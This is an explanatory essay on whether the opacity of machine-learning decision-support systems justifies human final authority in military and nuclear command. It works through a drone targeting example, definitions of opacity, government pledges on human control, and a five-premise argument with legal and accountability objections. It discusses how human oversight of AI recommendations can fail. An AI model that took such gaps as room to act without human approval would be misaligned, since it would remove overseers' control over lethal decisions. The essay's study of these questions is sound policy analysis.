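# AI opacity as a reason for human final authority in high-stakes command systems

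## Machine recommendations and human authority in command systems

A command system is the people, procedures and equipment through which an organisation gathers information, decides and gives orders, as in a military headquarters. Armed forces now use machine-learning software in these systems to flag possible targets, sort intelligence and suggest courses of action. Nobody can fully follow how this software gets from its inputs to its outputs. This opacity is a common argument for leaving the final decision to a person, especially where an error could start a war or kill many people. Nuclear weapons are the usual example, but the argument applies in any headquarters where officers act on recommendations whose reasoning they cannot inspect.

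Suppose a drone films a valley road during a conventional war. A vision model draws a box around one shape in the footage and labels it "mobile missile launcher" with a score of 0.91. An analyst looks at the box and the image under it. If she thinks the shape is a fuel truck, she deletes the detection. If she accepts it, a staff officer can report it with a grid reference and a recommendation to strike before the vehicle moves, or hold it back and ask for a second source. The commander reads the report and decides whether to order the strike. An aircrew sent to the location may still break off if what they find does not match the description in the order.

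Four people or crews can stop this strike, but only the commander has final authority. Final authority is the power to accept or reject a recommended action, which does not happen without that acceptance. The analyst can reject the recommendation but cannot order anything, and the commander, who can order the strike, probably never sees the frame. By the time the detection reaches the commander, the 0.91 score has become "high confidence", and the report may not mention that software found the vehicle. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, considers it a serious danger in the nuclear case that leaders may not know AI has shaped their picture of events. A retired US general who once ran Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for applying AI to drone footage, he wants staffs to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning.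 Everyone in the chain can stop action on what the model flagged, but even with disclosure, a launcher that the model missed would appear in nobody's report.

### What a learned model contains

In a conventional program, a programmer writes the rules. A warning program might contain a line that raises an alarm when a heat source is hotter than one threshold and climbs faster than another. Anyone who reads code can find that line and question whether it is right. Machine learning replaces such rules with numbers that a computer adjusts until they fit a set of examples.

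A toy version shows the procedure. Describe each vehicle in the footage by a few measurements, x₁ to xₙ, such as length, engine heat and number of axles. The model multiplies each measurement by a number of its own and adds up the results,

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

then squeezes s into a score between 0 and 1. The w's and b are the model's parameters, and at the start they are more or less random. During training, developers feed in examples that people have already labelled, compare each score with the right answer, and have the computer nudge every parameter a little in the direction that would have made the error smaller. They repeat this over thousands or millions of examples. After that comes inference, which is simply the use of the finished model: the parameters stay put, and the computer runs the same sum on a vehicle that nobody has labelled. The 0.91 in the drone example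 is a number of this kind. It equals the chance that the vehicle is a launcher only if someone has checked the model's scores against known cases and found that they match.

A person could still interpret a system that used three measurements, since a large w for engine heat means that heat counts for a lot. Current systems instead take in raw pixels or text, pass the results of one layer of sums on to the next, and have millions or billions of parameters, no single one of which stands for "axle". *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, contrasts such systems with ordinary code, where a person can at least in principle follow the computer's path from input to output. All of an advanced learned system's knowledge is in its parameters, and even engineers who can see every one generally cannot turn them back into rules a person can understand.

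The numbers record correlations. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood on gravel, gravel will push the score up, and nothing in the output will show it. The same article adds that people can recognise bad outputs only where they have some ground truth to test them against. A military can collect ground truth for trucks and launchers, but hardly any for a nuclear attack. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"* (2024) notes that developers would therefore have to train a warning model on simulated attacks, and that the model might learn patterns that belong to the simulations and mean little in practice. This is a problem of reliability, which is how often a system is right under stated conditions of use. It differs slightly from opacity because it would remain even if people could interpret every parameter.

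### Advice, weapons and the loop

The software in the drone example is a decision-support system, which gives a human decision-maker assessments, predictions or recommendations but does not act on them. An autonomous weapon, as the US Defense Department defines it, can select and engage targets on its own once someone has activated it. The same vision model could be used to produce a line in a headquarters report or to pick targets for a munition that circles over the valley and dives on whatever scores above 0.9.

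With a human in the loop, the system cannot complete a given step until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system proceeds by itself while a person watches and can interrupt. If the operator cannot respond, because they have fainted or the radio link is down, the first system waits for approval while the second fires without it.

Which step a human approves matters as much as the approval itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes a fully automated chain that turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation, which a national leader then accepts or rejects. This arrangement has a human in the loop, but it is hardly reassuring, since the leader has nothing to go on except what the machine supplied. In nuclear practice, "human in the loop" historically meant more. The Arms Control Association describes a human role that included verifying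 and analysing information from the warning and communication systems and dealing with technical faults, as well as making the launch decision.

Writers on nuclear weapons also distinguish the authority from the equipment. In US doctrine, as Shanahan describes it, nuclear command and control (NC2) is the president's exercise of authority and direction over nuclear operations. It has five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to execute or stop. NC3, which adds "communications", consists of the facilities, equipment, links, procedures and people through which the president exercises that authority. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. The distinction matters here because a government can keep NC2 entirely in human hands, in that only the president decides, while software spreads through the NC3 systems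 and the ordinary intelligence networks that the president relies on to know what is happening. Leaders might have only minutes to decide under launch on warning, where a country fires its missiles before the incoming ones land, though in some other situations they would have days or weeks.

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, in every publicly known arrangement the leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons passes through a chain of people, not a button. These people must both deliver a genuine order to the launch crews and prevent a launch without one. Human authority over nuclear weapons therefore depends on many people besides the leader.

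### What armed forces use now

The broad outline of how conventional forces use AI is public. The Pentagon has deployed vision models through Project Maven, and Shanahan also discusses language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, as tools for scoping problems and analysing missions. US federal agencies were running pilots of generative AI when he wrote in September 2025. The Defense Department's plan for linking its command networks, Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, is meant to give commanders software that processes battlefield data and presents a list of possible responses.

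Much less is known about AI in nuclear command, and experts disagree even on the basic facts. In November 2024 the Arms Control Association stated that China, Russia and the United States were installing AI-powered analysis and decision-support systems in both their nuclear and conventional command networks. Less than a year later Shanahan found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or into formal nuclear decision procedures. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* is more cautious than either, stating that the public does not know how any specific nation uses AI for any specific purpose in nuclear command.

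Part of the disagreement is probably about where NC3 ends. In support of its view, the Arms Control Association cites the American plan for conventional networks, which lists integration with NC3, "where appropriate", as a main line of work. The plan is evidence of an intended connection, but weaker evidence that AI already runs inside a nuclear system. Shanahan thinks AI will almost certainly enter indirectly, through neighbouring systems. His view seems better supported by the public record.

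Some possible uses of AI are routine. People in nuclear headquarters write reports, almost certainly with software that completes their words, and nobody objects. Predicting which missile part will fail next, or planning a cruise missile's route in peacetime, leaves time for people to check the result. Fusing sensor data to judge whether an attack is under way, or proposing courses of action during a war, leaves much less time, and uses like these test whether a promise of human control is worth anything. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, evidently saw no conflict between faster decisions and human control. He told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", with the AI subordinate to human authority.

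### What governments have promised

The Biden administration made the fullest American promise in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of nuclear policy. It committed to keeping a human in the loop for "all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decisions to begin or end the use of nuclear weapons. It repeated the policy in an October 2024 framework on AI in national security. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had used nearly the same words in a 2022 joint paper for a United Nations meeting. Britain has separately promised to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons at all times, however it uses AI in its strategic systems. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

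These promises differ in scope. The American and three-power wording includes "informing" a decision, which ought to cover the warning data and the staff assessment. The Biden-Xi wording covers only the decision itself. Britain's "political control" could have either the broader or the narrower meaning. Even for the broadest version, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* finds it unclear whether "the loop" includes assessing early warning or recommending targets.

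The main American text for conventional weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop, because a commander can exercise judgment when choosing where and when to switch a weapon on, without approving each shot. The directive's central requirement applies to weapon systems, so it does not cover a model that only advises a staff, like the one in the drone example.

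It is unclear how much of this binds anyone in late 2026. A new administration can replace its predecessor's posture review without asking Congress. Shanahan calls the Biden-Xi consensus nonbinding and, eight months into Donald Trump's second term, thought it was not yet clear whether the new administration would follow through. He also notes that a draft of the State Department's declaration on responsible military AI contained the nuclear pledge, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. A statute is harder to undo, and in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025 Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. That clause protects human control over how the decision is carried out, but does much less to protect the information that reaches the president.

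After Trump and Xi's September 2026 summit in Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named with the administration's preferred term for AI, which was to meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. It also announced a channel for AI incidents, but did not say when the channel would start or which incidents would justify using it, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). According to China's readout, described by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. As reported, both governments discussed incidents and misuse, but neither had yet said who decides on the use of force.

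By the American account, the US and Chinese leaders discussed human control of military AI in November. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange practices for "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of the technology, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). It is less clear whether officials also held a session of the new dialogue, since AsiaOne's account of the trip mentions none.

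The agreement has little substance. Bessent first described it as covering any military decision, but later in the same interview he said that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved, which is a much narrower rule. Being involved also falls well short of having final authority. In the Chinese account, which Global Times carried in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for both countries to ensure that AI always remains under human control, but this was a statement about AI in general. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. Checking compliance would be hard anyway, because an inspector cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code that runs on it. Trump also told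 the Asia-Pacific leaders' session in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Korea JoongAng Daily reported in *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit*.

As quoted above, none of the pledges gives opacity as its reason. The three-power paper of 2022 does not mention AI and presents human control as long-standing policy. Directive 3000.09 comes closest to giving a technical reason, but its stated aim is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to unintended engagements, which is a concern about reliability. Analysts do raise opacity. The Arms Control Association warns that an opaque warning algorithm might misread a conventional strike as the prelude to a nuclear one. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too "brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis in nuclear decisions.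 For the launch decision itself, he argues instead that moral judgment and an understanding of context are human capacities that machines cannot replicate.

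## What it means for a system to be opaque

Opacity is the degree to which a given person cannot know how a system gets from its inputs to its outputs, so the same system can be more opaque to one person than to another. In the drone example, the vision model is least opaque to the engineers who built it, who know what kind of network it is, which pictures they trained it on and how it scored on test footage. It is more opaque to the analyst, who knows less but has used the model for months and can see the frame under each box. It is most opaque to the commander, who has only a line in a report.

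People often call such a model a black box, meaning that they can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow how it gets from one to the other. That describes the analyst's position well enough, but the commander is worse off, seeing neither the frame nor the score.

### Where opacity comes from

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep the workings secret, the observer may lack the technical skill to understand them, or the opacity may come from the nature of machine learning and the scale at which it operates. A headquarters can easily have all three at once, when the model is classified, the commander never studied statistics, and the network has millions of parameters.

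The remedy depends on the form of opacity. A security officer can end secrecy by granting a clearance, and a good course can improve technical skill. Neither helps with the opacity of machine learning, since the engineers have both clearance and skill and still cannot turn the parameters into rules. Burrell attributes this to a mismatch between high-dimensional mathematical optimisation and human reasoning, in a passage that Creel (2020) quotes in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*.

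### What there is to know

Most later writers start from a definition that the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys developed for computer simulations rather than AI. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009), he calls a process epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know at t all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible for X to know them all. Because the definition includes a time as well as a person, a strike recommendation can be opaque to everyone on the night it is made and much less so six months later to a board of inquiry that has the logs.

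The weak spot is the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, points out that one can divide a computation into elements of any size. If the elements are large, there are few enough for a scientist to know them all, so the process is not opaque. Nobody can know them all if they are as small as single additions, but it is doubtful that each addition matters. In the vision model, "the network scored the shape at 0.91" is one large element that anyone can know, while the millions of multiplications underneath are too small to be worth knowing one by one. An analyst would want something in between, such as how much the gravel and the axles each counted toward the score, but nobody has a list of the elements at that level.

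Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also treats opacity as a matter of degree. This seems right, but a headquarters also has reason to define opacity relative to a particular person, as Humphreys does. Beisbart worries that what is relevant would then depend on people's arbitrary interests, so that a process would stop being opaque to anyone who did not care about it. In a command system, the person's job determines what is relevant. A commander who has to decide on a strike needs to know what could make the recommendation wrong, whether or not it interests him.

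Creel distinguishes three things a person can know about a program: the algorithm, which is the general rule for turning inputs into outputs; how the code carries out that algorithm; and what happened on a particular run, with the actual data and hardware. She argues that a person can know any of these without the others, and gives examples from science. Climate modellers patch their programs with local fixes that have no basis in theory, until it is no longer clear what algorithm the whole program follows. Cosmologists on the Dark Energy Survey knew which function they wanted to calculate, but when they compared the results from two standard software packages, they found coding errors that nobody in the field had noticed. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a balloon-borne telescope, and nobody could tell from the algorithm or the code that this had happened.

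Engineers know the algorithm that trains a neural network. Creel notes that, at least for smaller networks, they could also trace an image through every layer and arrive at the same classification as the computer. But they do not know the algorithm the network has *learned*, meaning its rule for what makes something a launcher, and tracing one image would not reveal it. An engineer who worked through the whole calculation behind the 0.91 would know what happened on that run but might still be unable to predict what the model would do with the next truck.

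### In practice and in principle

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, instead distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A system is opaque in practice when someone could understand it with more skill or time. The user may lack training, a competent engineer may face too many connections to work through, or the developers may retrain the model so often that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A system is opaque in principle when no human, including its developers, is in a position to understand it. They suggest this could happen because nobody knows the mathematics or natural laws involved, because people cannot identify what a network's layers mean, or because the system can rewrite its own program while it runs. They conclude that nearly all machine-learning systems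 trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways.

The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but the claim about principle is open to the objection that engineers can inspect every weight in a network (the w's of the toy model). They could print out every multiplication behind the 0.91 and check it. For a big network this might take longer than a human life, but a schoolchild could check any single line. However, Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a computer following every molecule in a glass of water would produce a mountain of tape in which nobody would recognise turbulence or temperature. Similarly, someone who read the vision model's whole printout would have every number and still not know whether the gravel mattered.

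That is a serious lack, but it may not be permanent. The drone model does not rewrite itself, since its parameters stay fixed during use. The individual sums are elementary, even if nobody has a complete theory of why training works as well as it does. The best of the proposed causes is that nobody has yet identified what the layers mean, but researchers who study the internals of models are working on this. Wood and Rebera also argue that a learning system creates part of its own program, not necessarily under human oversight, so people may not know which parts came from the programmers and which from the data. But this is another practical limit, because developers who kept the training data, the order of the examples and the starting values could in theory retrace every adjustment, though the labour would be absurd.

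A better argument for "in principle" than the ones they give is that what a large network has learned may have no short description. Any account short enough for a person to grasp would then leave out something that matters. Such a network would be essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense, because the obstacle would lie in the nature of human beings. This may well be true of some networks, but their size alone doesn't establish it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, reads even Humphreys's "essential" modestly, as covering cases where people have no realistic means of getting past their limits. Today's large networks probably meet that standard, but it is safer to say that they are currently opaque in practice to everyone, including the people who built them.

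The difference hardly matters to a commander, who is short of time. Creel criticises Humphreys for describing opaque computations as too fast to follow, since people can examine the logs afterwards. This is a fair point about science, where a result can usually wait, but a commander must act on a recommendation to strike a vehicle before the vehicle moves. An explanation that arrives the next morning can help only a later inquiry. The academic blog Crooked Timber (2026) offers a version of Humphreys's idea that suits a headquarters better: a process is opaque when the responsible person cannot survey its steps in time. On this view, opacity often depends on the time and effort needed to survey the steps, and people accept some opacity in exchange for a better output.

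### Opacity and four things that resemble it

Complaints about opaque AI are often about a different problem. A system is unpredictable to someone who cannot tell beforehand what it will do, and unreliable if it is often wrong. It is complex if it has many interacting parts. Its output has hidden provenance if the user has no record of where the information came from and how it was processed. These problems often occur together, but each can occur alone.

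A system can be unreliable without being opaque or unpredictable. Suppose a program has a single rule, which is to report every vehicle longer than ten metres as a missile launcher. Anyone can read the rule and predict the output from a vehicle's length, but the reports are wrong nearly every time because most long vehicles are lorries. Unpredictability can also occur on its own, as when soldiers at a checkpoint draw lots to decide which car to search. Everyone understands the procedure and it works as intended, but nobody can say which car will be next.

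A division's movement timetable is complex because it has thousands of entries that depend on each other, but the officer who drew it up can explain why any given convoy leaves when it does and where she got the figures. Hidden provenance can occur even in a simple system. For example, a gunner enters two grid references into a program that calculates the distance between them. He could do the geometry himself, and the answer is correct, but he doesn't know who supplied the target's position or how they found it.

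Opacity alone is a little harder to find, because the most obvious examples of opaque systems are also complex. Suppose a soldier carries paper strips that turn red whenever blister agent touches them. The strips are simple and always right, and the soldier knows what they will do and who issued them. He has no idea how they work, although a chemist could quickly explain it to him.

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) describes the military version, an opaque system that people test under a great many conditions and that always functions as intended. He concludes that people could reasonably judge such a system capable and reliable without understanding it, but this conclusion depends largely on the testing. Without it, opacity makes the other problems harder to find. Wood and Rebera note that users of an opaque system may not know what mistakes it could make, and so cannot restrict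 its use to situations where those mistakes would not arise. The single-rule program has a far higher error rate than any vision model an army would buy, but anyone who reads the rule can see which vehicles it will misclassify.

### Hard cases

An anti-radiation missile finds and attacks objects that emit the radio signature of a radar station or a jammer. It counts as an autonomous weapon because it selects its own target after launch. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, observes that most weapons of this kind use no AI and that many have been in service for decades. An aircrew can state the missile's rule in one sentence, but they may not know what else will be transmitting in the area when it arrives. Understanding the missile better would not tell them, because this is a fact about the battlefield. Autonomy therefore does not imply opacity. Nor does opacity imply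 autonomy, since the vision model in the drone example is opaque but cannot strike anything by itself.

A trained dog that sits when it smells explosives is opaque, because its handler cannot follow what happens between the smell and the sitting. Scientists can inspect the dog's brain less fully than a neural network, since they cannot print out the state of every cell. Yet a handler who has worked with the dog for years can usually predict what it will do, and Wood bases an account of how soldiers should work with AI on this comparison. People are opaque in the same sense. Both Wood and Crooked Timber point out that human minds are opaque to each other, and commanders have always acted on the judgment of staff officers whose thinking they could not inspect. Opacity therefore cannot distinguish machine advice from human advice. Any reason to treat them differently must be more specific, such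 as how much experience people have of the ways each goes wrong.

Suppose an ally supplies a warning program made up of two hundred written rules and classifies the rules. Its programmers can read them, but to the commander who receives its alarms, the program is as opaque as a neural network would be. Creel expressly excludes such cases because she is interested in what baffles skilled people with full access. Her choice is sensible for a philosopher of science but would be a poor one here, since the commander has to act on the alarm whatever the reason for his ignorance. Still, the ally could quickly end that ignorance by sending him the rules, whereas the makers of a neural network have no such document to send.

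The most awkward case is a language model's summary inside an ordinary-looking report. An intelligence section used to have a sergeant read forty intercepted messages and write half a page on them. Now the section gives the messages to a language model, and somebody pastes the result under the usual heading. The half page is clear, and the commander does not know that an opaque system wrote it. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) predicts more generally that as organisations insert language models into their administrative processes, the models will displace steps that people could survey. Here the displaced step is the sergeant's work, which the commander could have checked by asking him which messages he had relied on and whether he had left any out.

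The summary is opaque to the commander under Humphreys's definition, because the commander is ignorant of nearly every element of the process that produced it. The commander's more immediate problem is that he does not know a language model wrote the summary. Until he knows that, even a complete theory of how such models work would not help him. The disclosure rule that Shanahan wants for nuclear planning would solve this problem, but the commander would still not know why the summary mentioned one message and ignored another.

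### What the commander does not know

In the drone example, one thing the commander does not know is when the model will fail. He might know from test results that it finds nine launchers in ten, but he can infer little from that average about how it will perform on a gravel road at dusk, or against an enemy who has started to park fuel trucks under camouflage nets. To find out, he would need somebody to have tested the model in those conditions, or he would need to understand the rule it has learned well enough to work out where it fails. Nobody at present understands a large network that well.

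He also does not know why the model picked out this vehicle. The 0.91 may have come from the shape of the chassis or from the road surface. Knowing why the model picked something out is different from knowing when it fails or whether it is right. In an example from Wood and Rebera, an opaque system warns a security officer about a dangerous person, and she checks the video and sees that the person is unarmed. She has caught the error but does not know what caused it, so she cannot say who the system will flag next.

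Finally, he does not know what evidence the recommendation rests on. The report may omit that the detection came from one frame of one drone's footage. Of the gaps in his knowledge, this one has the least to do with machine learning, and a staff that kept proper records could close most of it. It may also be the most dangerous, because if a second report about the launcher arrives from another section, the commander will probably take it as confirmation, although the other section may have worked from the same frame.

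## The argument from opacity to human final authority

A commander who does not know when a model fails, why it picked out this vehicle or what evidence the report rests on has an obvious reason not to let the software order the strike. Written out in full, the argument for leaving that decision to a person has five premises:

1. The system is opaque to the people who rely on it.
2. They therefore cannot tell from the system alone when it is wrong.
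3. Some of its errors would be catastrophic or irreversible.
4. A person with final authority would stop enough of these errors.
5. The delay and mistakes that this person adds cost less than the errors stopped.

The conclusion is that a person should have final authority over what the system recommends.

Opacity and danger (premises 1 and 3) are not enough to establish the conclusion, because an army that worries about an opaque and dangerous system could also test it for longer, use it only for harmless jobs or refuse to buy it. The International Committee of the Red Cross prefers refusal in the nuclear case. Its *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that states never build AI decision-support systems into nuclear command and control. Only premises 4 and 5 favour a human veto over these other remedies, and they are the hardest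 to support.

### What each premise needs

Premise 1 requires only a description of the system and of the person who relies on it. That description is easy to give for a large neural network and a commander who reads about its detections in a staff report.

Premise 2 is about detecting errors. Zhou and Greipl, a legal adviser at the ICRC and a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argued in 2024 that machine learning makes wrong outputs more difficult to identify because users find it harder to understand how and why the system produced them. "More difficult" is weaker than "cannot" and probably closer to the truth. Some errors are obvious from the output, such as a missile launcher detected in the middle of a lake. A confidence score that testers have checked can also help. The analyst then knows that about nine in every hundred detections scored 0.91 are wrong, but she cannot tell from the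 screen which nine. In this sense premise 2 is true of many systems, but showing that it is true of a particular one requires comparing its outputs with the right answers under realistic conditions.

Whether an error would be catastrophic (premise 3) depends more on how the software is used than on the software itself. An army could use the same vision model to count lorries at a depot or to pick out vehicles for a strike. Supporting the premise means tracing who would act on a wrong output, what they would do, and whether anyone could undo it. The Pentagon seems to have kept its strictest wording for the worst case, nuclear weapons. According to Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024), the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review contained the only mention of a human in the loop in the department's strategy and policy.

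Premise 4 is an empirical claim about people at work. Wood and Rebera think highly of human judgment, yet they list several reasons why a person in the loop may be unable to intervene. That person may not understand the system or its effects well enough, may not see every step that matters, may be too slow (as any human would be in high-frequency trading), or may be too inclined to trust machines. According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, having a human in the loop sometimes works less well than not having one. This does not refute the premise, since it concerns only some cases, but anyone who relies on the premise needs evidence about reviewers who do this kind of task, at this pace, with this information. The premise also needs a standard for "enough", because stopping nine false alarms in ten would be an excellent record for most warning systems but a terrible one for nuclear attack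 warnings.

An officer who rejected every recommendation would stop every false alarm, but he would also make the system useless. Premise 5 rules out this kind of review by counting the correct recommendations a reviewer rejects and the time the review takes. The premise should also count the attention the review uses. Wood and Rebera treat judgment as a limited supply that runs down with fatigue and overload, so an officer who uses it on routine approvals has less left for difficult ones.

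Delay does much more harm in some tasks than in others. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* gives a cyber defence example in which an adversary's AI finds and weaponises a vulnerability within minutes while the recommended patch waits for human review. In targeting, delay can help. The ICRC recommends that armed forces slow down at certain points to leave time for deliberation, a practice known as tactical patience. Even with good figures for all of this, someone would still have to judge how many escaped launchers are as bad as one bombed fuel truck with its driver inside, because no measurement can settle that.

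The premises also do not fully support the conclusion, because a second machine might stop the same errors faster and more cheaply. *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes one such machine, a program whose sole job is to flag reference data that is older than the target's last confirmed status. Wood and Rebera accept that machine overseers, which do not get tired or distracted, may be appropriate in some cases. They prefer people because people can respond to features of a situation that nobody could codify. They add that developers would probably have already built any codifiable features into the system. This is a good argument against a program made of written rules, but a weaker one against learned systems, which pick up patterns that nobody wrote down. Unless people have some advantage of this kind, the five premises show that recommendations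 need a check, but not that a person has to do it.

### The unarmed person

Wood and Rebera's example of the security officer and the unarmed person shows the argument at its best. An object-recognition system wrongly flags the person as armed, but it cannot act without the officer's decision. She sees no weapon in the video and takes no action.

They then imagine the same recogniser inside an autonomous weapon that selects and engages whatever it identifies as a threat. Its users cannot set limits that rule out a mistake they do not foresee. If the weapon is also out of radio range of its operator, nobody can call it off once it has begun to attack. The unarmed person may die because of an error that the officer caught in the first case by looking at a screen.

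All five premises are plausible here. The flag itself contained no sign of the error, a killing is irreversible, and the officer's review prevented one with only a short delay. But the recogniser is equally opaque in both cases, and the difference is that nobody looks at the video in the second. A recogniser with the same flaw but readable rules would lead to the same attack, unless somebody had read the rules beforehand and noticed the flaw. Opacity matters in this example because it removes that earlier chance to prevent the error, which makes the final review more important.

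The example also favors premise 4, because the system made a mistake about something visible and the officer had the footage. If the system had instead flagged the man as a likely bomber because of where his phone had been over the past month, the video of him walking down a street would not show whether he was one. The officer would have the same final authority, but nothing in front of her would help her use it. If the system had failed to flag an armed man, she would probably not have opened the footage at all.

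### The legal version

The argument so far has treated the person as a check on errors, but some arguments for human authority would still hold even if the machine made fewer errors than any person. Providence recommends deciding what the human's task in war is before asking where a machine could help, and the legal version of the argument follows that order.

As the ICRC reads international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in armed conflict, those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must themselves determine whether it is lawful, and they remain accountable for that judgment. They may use software to help them, and the ICRC thinks that well-designed software could reduce harm to civilians. But they may not launch an attack solely because the software recommended it, without assessing its lawfulness, which the ICRC describes as acting as a human rubber stamp. To make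 that assessment, they need grounds they can examine.

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, applies this to the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The standard is what a trained and competent commander would decide under similar conditions. A destroyed launcher and a dead family can't be measured in a common unit, so the commander has to weigh them case by case, and Dorsey argues that no calculation can replace that judgment.

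Dorsey's main example of what can go wrong does not depend on AI. Several militaries have used a "non-combatant casualty cut-off value", a number of expected civilian deaths below which officers may be able to approve a strike without going to a higher level. The rule is easy to understand, but Dorsey objects to it because a fixed number replaces judgment about the particular case, and she fears that AI will spread this habit faster and more widely. She also warns about anchoring, where a commander stays close to a machine's early casualty estimate even after new information points elsewhere, which could happen even if the estimate were fully transparent.

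The legal duty does not depend on opacity. In *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, the ICRC comments on a report it commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel and states that people remain responsible "whatever the machine, computer program, or weapon system used". Opacity does affect how well they can do their duty. A commander who can't read the software's rules has to find another way to check whether its casualty estimate included the house next to the target. The ICRC says that users must never treat an AI system's output as the sole basis for a legal assessment, and it makes no exception for systems whose workings they understand.

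Autonomous weapons are a partial exception, because the ICRC bases a legal conclusion about them on opacity. It argues that if users cannot understand, predict or explain such a weapon's output, they lack control over its effects, and the weapon is therefore indiscriminate by nature. But users may not need to understand a weapon to control it. An aircrew has to predict where a weapon's effects will fall, and enough testing might allow them to do so even if nobody can explain how the weapon works. The ICRC could answer that testing will not be enough, since enemies change their behaviour once a war starts and the training data soon goes out of date. That is a serious objection, but it concerns unpredictability rather than opacity, and it would also apply to an intelligible weapon that was badly suited to the new conditions.

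The legal version of the argument also supports a weaker requirement than human final authority over every strike. The ICRC proposes to regulate, rather than ban, predictable autonomous weapons that attack only objects. It would limit the kinds of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, and it wants a person to be able to supervise and intervene as far as is feasible. A commander who used such a weapon would have to make most of the legal judgments when she switched it on.

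### The accountability version

After a strike on the wrong vehicle, someone has to be able to explain the decision and take the consequences. Wood and Rebera argue that a machine can take over the functional part of a person's role, but that responsibility can pass only to other people. This would also be true of a fully transparent machine. A court that could read every line of a targeting program could still try only the people who wrote, bought or used it.

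*Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means* denies that accountability requires understanding how a system works. Nobody expects a naval officer who authorises a Tomahawk cruise missile to understand its guidance algorithm. She has to know what the missile can do, how it fails and which rules govern its use, and with that knowledge she is accountable for deciding to fire it. By the same reasoning, an army could hold an officer accountable for using an opaque model if somebody had measured the model's error rates and failure modes and the officer knew them.

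This seems right but incomplete, because few officers are likely to know a learned model as well as they know a missile. If the model fails in a way that no test had revealed, the officer has a reasonable excuse. The ICRC warns that the way decision-support systems work may make accountability difficult, especially individual criminal responsibility, which generally depends on what a person intended or knew. Opacity therefore makes accountability harder to achieve, and giving a person final authority does not solve the problem. It ensures that a named officer approved the order, but if she could not have discovered the error, punishing her would be unfair and would do little to prevent the next one. The officials who chose to deploy the system may bear more responsibility than she does.

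### Whether the argument defeats itself

Premises 1 and 2 are meant to show why the system needs a person over it, but if the officer cannot tell when the system is wrong, it is unclear how she would know when to overrule it. In *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War*, published in MIT Technology Review, the cognitive neuroscientist Maoz (2026) concludes that the human in the loop is an illusion. According to *Measure What the Machine Does, Not What It Means*, a reply to Maoz, he sees an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what a human overseer can understand before the trigger is pulled, and he calls for research into the inner workings of models.

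The objection is a problem for the five premises. A person who cannot see why the machine recommends a strike has no grounds for accepting or rejecting the recommendation. If she decided by tossing a coin, she would stop about half of the errors and about half of the correct recommendations. The more completely premises 1 and 2 are true, the less reason there is to believe premise 4. The objection is also a problem for the other versions of the argument, because a commander without grounds for her decision cannot judge whether an attack is lawful, and can explain it afterwards only by saying that the machine recommended it.

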